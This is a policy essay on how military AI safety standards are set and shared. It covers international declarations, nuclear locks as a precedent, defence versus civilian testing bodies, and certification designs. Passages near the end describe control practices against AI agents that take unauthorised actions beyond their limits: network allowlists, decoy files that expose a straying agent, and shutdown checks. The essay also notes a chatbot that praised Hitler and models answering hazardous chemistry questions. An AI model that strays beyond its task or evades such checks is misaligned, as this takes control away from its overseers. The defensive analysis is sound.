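The later total comes from the list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). The list includes Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Pakistan and Ukraine, but not Russia, India, Israel, the United States or China. Eight of NATO's 32 members are also missing, including Poland and the three Baltic states. Having a dangerous neighbour does not always keep a country from making such promises, since Finland signed, and so did Ukraine in the middle of a war.

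Some states may have declined to sign the declaration for reasons unrelated to AI. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that tension between the United States and its European allies made several governments hesitant to sign joint agreements. According to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, China sent a delegation, which spoke of openness, mutual learning and the use of military AI in peacekeeping.

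RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, was unsure that there would be a fourth summit and thought that any future one would have to move beyond final documents. UNIDIR (2026), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, notes that the third summit's final document also makes putting principles into practice a priority. A summit where ten countries compared how they had tested the same kind of drone might do more for safety than an agreement among sixty that testing matters.

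### Do standards spread?

A shared vocabulary for AI ethics has spread quickly among allies. The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles in 2020, NATO agreed on six in 2021, and Britain published five in 2022. All three lists include reliability and human responsibility, and the American and NATO lists also include the less obvious principle that AI should be "governable". This overlap is decent evidence that the Pentagon set an example, though their writers also read the same research and attended the same meetings.

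Late in 2024, the Pentagon was preparing versions of its interactive guides for other users, including allies, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing 'Responsible AI' guides for defense, intelligence, interagency*. Fourteen months later, the Pentagon's new strategy changed the meaning of "responsible AI", but Britain kept JSP 936 and its principles. A standard can therefore outlast the commitment of the country that first promoted it, at least where another government has written it into its own rules.

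There is much less sign that tests have spread. No two countries are publicly known to routinely accept each other's test results for military AI systems. In December 2025 MOD's ethics panel was still discussing how an updated policy document might emphasise its fit with NATO's principles. The panel also wanted case studies explaining the benefits and limitations of particular AI products, according to MOD's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025). Such studies would help allies more than another list of values, because foreign engineers could repeat the trials.

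### Nuclear locks as a precedent

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from using a weapon without a code from higher authority. These guard against unauthorised use rather than accidents. American officials described the idea openly, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would build something similar, because the United States would be safer if no Soviet officer could start a war alone.

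Later attempts had mixed results. In the 1990s, American and Russian laboratory scientists worked together to secure Russia's nuclear materials, but when Chinese weapons scientists asked about locks, the United States declined to share the technology. After 2001, the United States helped Pakistan with guarding and training but did not share its most advanced locks. The United States worried about revealing secrets, and Pakistani officials feared a hidden switch that would let Washington disable their weapons.

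In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding attributes this pattern largely to how complex the technology is. A state can pass on a simple idea, such as putting a coded lock on a bomb, in a speech. A complex system also needs tacit knowledge, the practical skill that engineers can't fully write down, so the two sides' experts have to work together. They can do this without giving away weapon designs only if they have built trust over time. American and Russian scientists had that trust in the 1990s, but political suspicion in Washington cut short the contacts with China.

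His account fits the cases well, but the cases are few, and politics changed along with the technology. Russia in the 1990s was poor, cooperative and eager for American funding, so its scientists might have accepted help with complex systems even without much trust.

Some AI safety methods, like the simple lock, are easy to explain. A state could tell a rival to keep AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, or to fit uncrewed boats with a timer that stops them when they lose contact. Other methods depend on tacit knowledge. Even if a country published all its test software, a rival would still need experienced people to judge whether the test cases resembled a real battle.

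A more serious difference is that many AI safety methods make the system better at its job, whereas a nuclear lock doesn't make the bomb more powerful. The entries below are judgements about what a rival would gain.

| Method shared | Gain in safety | Gain in military capability |
|---|---|---|
| A standard form for reporting accidents | Engineers learn from past failures | Small, if the reports themselves stay private |
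| A timer that ends a mission after lost contact | Fewer runaway systems | Small |
| A list of the conditions that testers try | Fewer untested cases | Moderate, because it hints at the sender's weak points |
| A way to train classifiers for fog and camouflage | Fewer attacks on the wrong target | Large |
| Red-team attacks that fooled the sender's model | Better defences | Large, because the rival can use them |

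Suppose a rival's anti-tank drone recognises 60 per cent of the tanks it meets and attacks a bus once in 200 flights. Sharing a training method with the rival would raise recognition to 80 per cent and cut attacks on buses to one in 1,000 flights. Over 1,000 flights, with one tank met on each, the drones would attack four fewer buses and recognise 200 more tanks. An army that might face those drones would not share the method, even if it cared about the people on the buses.

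The motive for sharing is weaker too. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities, so the United States gained directly from Soviet locks. When a rival's drone hits a bus, the victims usually live outside the country that would do the sharing. Today's motive is closest to the Cold War one where one side's error could start a war, as with AI that interprets early-warning radar or steers armed boats through a crowded strait. Danzig's advice to help opponents avoid accidents is most practical in these cases. Two navies could agree on a signal that means "this vessel has lost contact with its operators" without explaining how their software works. They would still need to stop an enemy from faking the signal.

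## Should defence or civilian bodies lead on AI safety standards?

Armed forces don't have to write the safety tests they use or share. Civilian institutes already evaluate frontier models, and the European Union regulates those models. The case for military leadership consists of six claims, some of which show only that civilian testers need better access.

### The case for defence leadership

Armed forces can use command authority to turn advice into rules. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, describes the Air Force's guidebook on buying AI as the most structured process that any American service has. Yet programme offices adopt it inconsistently because it is informal guidance. Courtney, a US Navy engineering officer, wants a binding instruction for the whole department. But a later leader can cancel an instruction, and it can't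 make a company test its model. Auditors could check a sample of programmes to settle whether offices would follow an instruction more faithfully than a guidebook.

Armed forces also have the ranges, aircraft and money for expensive trials. In DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, test pilots supervised AI that flew air combat, and they often took over too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo, uses the case to argue for testing people and AI together. Few civilian institutes could have run that experiment. But having the equipment doesn't guarantee a large budget for testing AI. The memo proposed adding $10 million to an existing $10 million for testing and research. The existing sum is no more than the American civilian testing centre gets in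 a year. The Pentagon has since halved its operational test office.

Staff with security clearances can test against real threats. A tester who has never seen an enemy's latest decoy can't check whether it fools a drone. According to the Federation of American Scientists memo, outside vendors probably couldn't fully reproduce the Pentagon's classified threat models or its knowledge of unusual cases. That is probably right, but civilians can hold clearances too. MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, both government-funded research centres, already do secure work for defence agencies. The need for clearances is therefore only a weak reason to put the military in charge, because the government could meet it by clearing more civilian testers.

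The memo argues, plausibly, that armed forces would pay more attention to robustness because they have enemies, and military AI may face jamming, deception and data unlike anything in its training. But this motive had not yet led to a rule by April 2026. Courtney found that neither the Pentagon's manual on the operational testing of AI nor the defence act for fiscal 2026 made red-teaming a formal stage of testing a model. Courtney warns that the Pentagon could field systems that perform well until somebody deliberately attacks them, and proposes a compulsory round of attacks drawn from a catalogue by NIST, the civilian standards institute.

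The armed forces have an established practice of investigating accidents, and AI companies have nothing as settled. After a serious crash, the American services usually hold a safety investigation, in which investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality so that they speak openly, and a separate legal investigation, whose report may become public. But an investigation starts only when somebody notices an accident. A crashed aircraft leaves wreckage, but nobody may think to check a wrong sentence in an intelligence summary. No service seems to have published figures on how many AI failures it has investigated, which would show how well the practice carries over to AI.

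In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency says Directive 3000.09 already provides a defence standard and calls high quality "the only true form of safety". The article recommends approving a model for a particular use instead of declaring it safe for all government use. This is good advice, but the directive contains no threshold that a tester could apply. Higher quality also doesn't guarantee safety, since a drone that gets better at finding tanks may still attack buses.

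### The case against

When a safety standard is secret, developers can't build to it and outside scientists can't point out its mistakes. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a classified test of the cyber capabilities of frontier models. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the order asks developers to give the government access to any model above a secret threshold for up to 30 days before selected partners receive it. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but in September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not released it.

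In October Trump put the director of national intelligence in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which also includes Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who runs the Barrier Removal Board. The force must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argues in Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that these appointments treat model safety as a matter for secrecy and executive discretion, to the detriment of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Secrecy can also hurt the military's own users. A former US military official told Vincent that a lack of transparency creates a real risk of people misusing or misapplying AI.

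A test loses its value once models have trained on its questions, so there is a fair case for keeping the questions secret, but only the questions. A defence ministry could still publish how many there were, what conditions they covered and how often the model failed. On the evidence so far, the Pentagon publishes very little of this.

The second complaint is that the military evaluates its own work. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told DefenseScoop that independent assessment of suppliers' claims has always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems. She said testing normally takes much longer than the Pentagon took to award its four frontier-model contracts in 2025. The Federation of American Scientists says the June order has a similar weakness because it lets the director of the NSA, a Pentagon agency, both set the test and decide which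 models meet it.

Suppose a secret test of 200 hacking tasks sets the threshold for a dangerous model at 90 per cent, but 30 of the tasks have faulty answer keys that reject correct solutions. Even a perfect model would score only 85 per cent. An outside assessor would probably spot the problem quickly, while an office that had written the test might conclude that no model was dangerous yet.

The usual argument for defence leadership is that soldiers have the best reason to demand safe equipment, because they can die when it fails. That reason is weaker when failures kill bystanders, or when the official who approves the weapon will never be near it.

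Military missions can also justify risks that civilians would refuse. If an uncrewed helicopter crashed once in 500 flights, no aviation authority would let it carry commuters. But if waiting for a crewed aircraft would raise a wounded soldier's chance of dying by 5 percentage points, the uncrewed one would be much safer. Engineers can measure the crash rate, but whether to accept it is a judgement that depends on the flight's purpose. An air-taxi company could therefore use the army's method of measuring crashes but shouldn't adopt its limit. Military limits can also be stricter than civilian ones. Khlaaf thought that the four commercial models would probably fail the usual defence thresholds for critical work.

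New leaders can reverse a defence ministry's policy, as Hegseth did when he changed the meaning of "responsible AI" in January 2026. The American civilian centre has been no steadier. According to the Associated Press, its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months. The centre then stopped publishing its assessments, and two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Frequent reversals are a reason to put standards into statute, whichever body runs them.

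The last objection is that the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them. The Pentagon conceded something close to this in 2018, and the October 2026 audit found that most of its responsible AI posts were empty. Khlaaf answers that a supplier's expertise doesn't make it a neutral judge. She pointed to xAI's Grok model, which praised Hitler after the company changed its standing instructions. A company that can change its model's behaviour so easily needs someone else to check the model. Civilian agencies are short of experts too, so the shortage doesn't favour them over the military.

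### What civilian bodies can do

| Body | Power over AI developers | Resources | Reach into military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, the US standards institute | None; it writes voluntary standards | Long experience of measurement | The Pentagon can adopt its methods |
| Its AI centre, now called CAISSI | None; developers cooperate by choice | $10 million a year, no permanent head | Joint guidance with the NSA |
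| UK AI Security Institute | None of its own; access is by agreement | About $80 million a year | Can advise, can't veto |
| European Commission, under the EU AI Act | Can demand documents, evaluate general-purpose models and impose fines | A dedicated AI office | None over systems used only for military purposes |

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. It has much less power than the federal road safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets binding standards. CAISSI can't require a developer to submit a model or fix one. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act, even on tasks like booking a flight.

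CAISSI has produced some technical work. In October 2026 it and the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered roughly 67 per cent, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Models often answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. The test deals with misuse, so it wouldn't help an army judge how often a navigation aid makes a mistake. A NIST platform launched in July is closer to that need because it grades models in selected areas on data reserved for the purpose, according to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026).

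Scale AI has also worked on tests for the Pentagon since February 2024. Civilian and military evaluators may therefore be less independent than they look. If the company misjudged how to score a model's refusals, both could repeat its error.

The UK AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISSI's budget, which lets it do more of its own research. It belongs to the science ministry and has no statutory powers, so it can't make a company give it a model or stop the Ministry of Defence from fielding one.

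The EU has the strongest powers. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes or runs them. The Act's preamble explains that the EU treaties leave national security to member states, and that international law is the better framework for lethal force.

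The exclusion depends on use, so the Act can apply to some uses of a product and not others. It doesn't apply when an army buys a camera system that recognises buried explosives, but it does if the police later use that system to search a railway station. A frontier model sold to banks as well as armies must still meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models, which gives a European army some indirect protection. However, the Act doesn't require that army to test whether the model can tell a tank from a bus.

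The White House accord of September 2026 relies on the companies instead. Six of them promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor by 31 December and a review by independent board members by 31 January 2027, according to the broadcaster CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). No civilian or military body can formally enforce these promises, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), so the accord is weaker than the EU's law.

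### What the AI Action Plan assigned

The White House tried to make defence and civilian bodies work together in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. According to Pistillo and Stix, the plan gave the Pentagon, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, NIST and NIST's AI centre two tasks: refining the Pentagon's frameworks and toolkits for responsible and generative AI, and publishing a standard on AI assurance for the intelligence agencies.

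As of early December 2026, neither a jointly refined framework nor the intelligence standard seems to be public, though the standard may exist in classified form. In its January strategy, the Pentagon told its AI office to bring existing guidance into line with faster adoption. That is far from the refinement Pistillo and Stix hoped for, which included tests for deception and sabotage.

The clearest joint product is a set of ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and evaluate advanced agents. CAISSI, the NSA and the federal cyber-security agency CISA published it on 16 October 2026, and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that NIST called the practices a step towards a recommendation in a different part of the plan. They cover cases where an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker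 directed and that break the limits set for it, so they are guidance on accidents in the strict sense. For operators, the practices include blocking all network connections except those on an approved list, planting decoy files that reveal an agent straying outside its task, and checking that the shutdown mechanism works before restarting.

A military test range could use all of these practices. The practices also include near-miss reports from companies to both CAISSI and the NSA, which could give a civilian and a defence body the same evidence. But reporting is voluntary beyond existing legal duties, and the practices cover only training and evaluation, so they don't apply to a drone that strays in combat.

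### Mixed designs

Civilian bodies could decide how to measure an AI system's failures, while the armed forces decide how many they will accept. NIST might specify how to count a classifier's wrong labels, how many independent trials a claim needs and how to report results in fog. The Army would then require fewer than one wrong label in 1,000 for a weapon and perhaps one in 50 for a tool that sorts maintenance photographs. This would prevent a programme office from seeing the results and then choosing the measure that makes its system look best. However, NIST has noted a lack of agreement on how to measure whether AI is trustworthy, so civilian bodies can't yet provide suitable measures for some systems.

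The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes a version of this in which the Pentagon's AI office leads and agencies such as NIST help maintain a shared store of tests. The Pentagon often buys a prototype before it commits to full production. To enforce the test results, Pistillo and Stix would make the production contract depend on passing tests agreed in the prototype deal. A supplier that failed would lose the larger sale, so it would have more reason to cooperate than under a voluntary framework.

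The Federation of American Scientists proposes using government-funded research centres such as MITRE as outside assessors for the NSA's secret test. NIST would publish the criteria for companies that want early access to models, and cleared agencies would keep the final decision. This arrangement would catch the faulty answer keys without revealing the questions. The centres take no money from AI developers but depend on defence contracts, so they may find it easier to criticise a company's model than the NSA's test.

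An independent safety authority inside the armed forces would deal with self-grading more directly. Britain created one for military aircraft after an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. In 2009, an official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that those who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had widely assumed it was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. Britain set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010, separate from the people who buy and fly military aircraft. It later became part of a wider Defence Safety Authority.

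An AI branch of such a body would prevent a programme manager with a deadline from deciding alone that the evidence is good enough. If the manager claimed after 300 clean trials that a drone attacks the wrong vehicle less than once in 1,000 flights, the authority could demand the 2,700 further trials needed to support the claim. Its staff could have clearances, which answers the argument about threats. It would need a legal power to stop systems from being fielded. It would also need a minimum staff set in law, because a minister without the power to abolish it could still cut its staff. It couldn't make a commercial supplier cooperate, a problem the Orange Book's evaluators never solved.

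Tiered certification is meant to stop testers from spending the same effort on a travel chatbot as on a weapon. Courtney proposes a joint board, chaired by the head of the Pentagon's AI office, with three routes to approval:

| Type of AI | Route | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk office tools, such as chatbots and document summaries | Automated security scans and performance tests | 72 hours |
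| Mission support, such as logistics and intelligence aids | Review of another service's certificate | 15 days |
| Safety-critical systems, such as targeting and autonomous weapons | Full assurance case before a joint authority | None stated |

The middle route addresses the waste of test evidence between services. At present, if the Air Force certifies a model that predicts faults in aircraft engines, the Navy does not have to look at the evidence before adapting the model for ship turbines. Suppose the model misses no faults in 2,400 Air Force trials and 600 Navy trials. The Navy's trials alone put the upper bound on the miss rate at one fault in 200. Pooling all 3,000 trials lowers it to one in 1,000, provided that engines and turbines fail in similar ways. Courtney proposes sending a standard file with each model, listing its training data, its borrowed components and the results of attacks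 on it, so that a second service can judge whether that condition holds.

The sorting into tiers is the weakest point. Courtney puts document summaries in the quickest tier, but a model approved for summarising meeting notes could end up summarising intelligence for a targeting staff. Tiers should therefore be assigned by use rather than by model, and moving a model to a riskier task should trigger a new review.

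The board's incentives also need improving. Courtney reasonably worries that it might become a bottleneck and that the services would resist it. Under the proposal, certification would return to the individual services if the board missed its own deadlines during its first 18 months. The board could therefore lose its authority for taking an extra week to find a fault, but not for approving a dangerous model on time. Judging the board on the serious faults that appear after certification, as well as on speed, would give it a reason to look for them.
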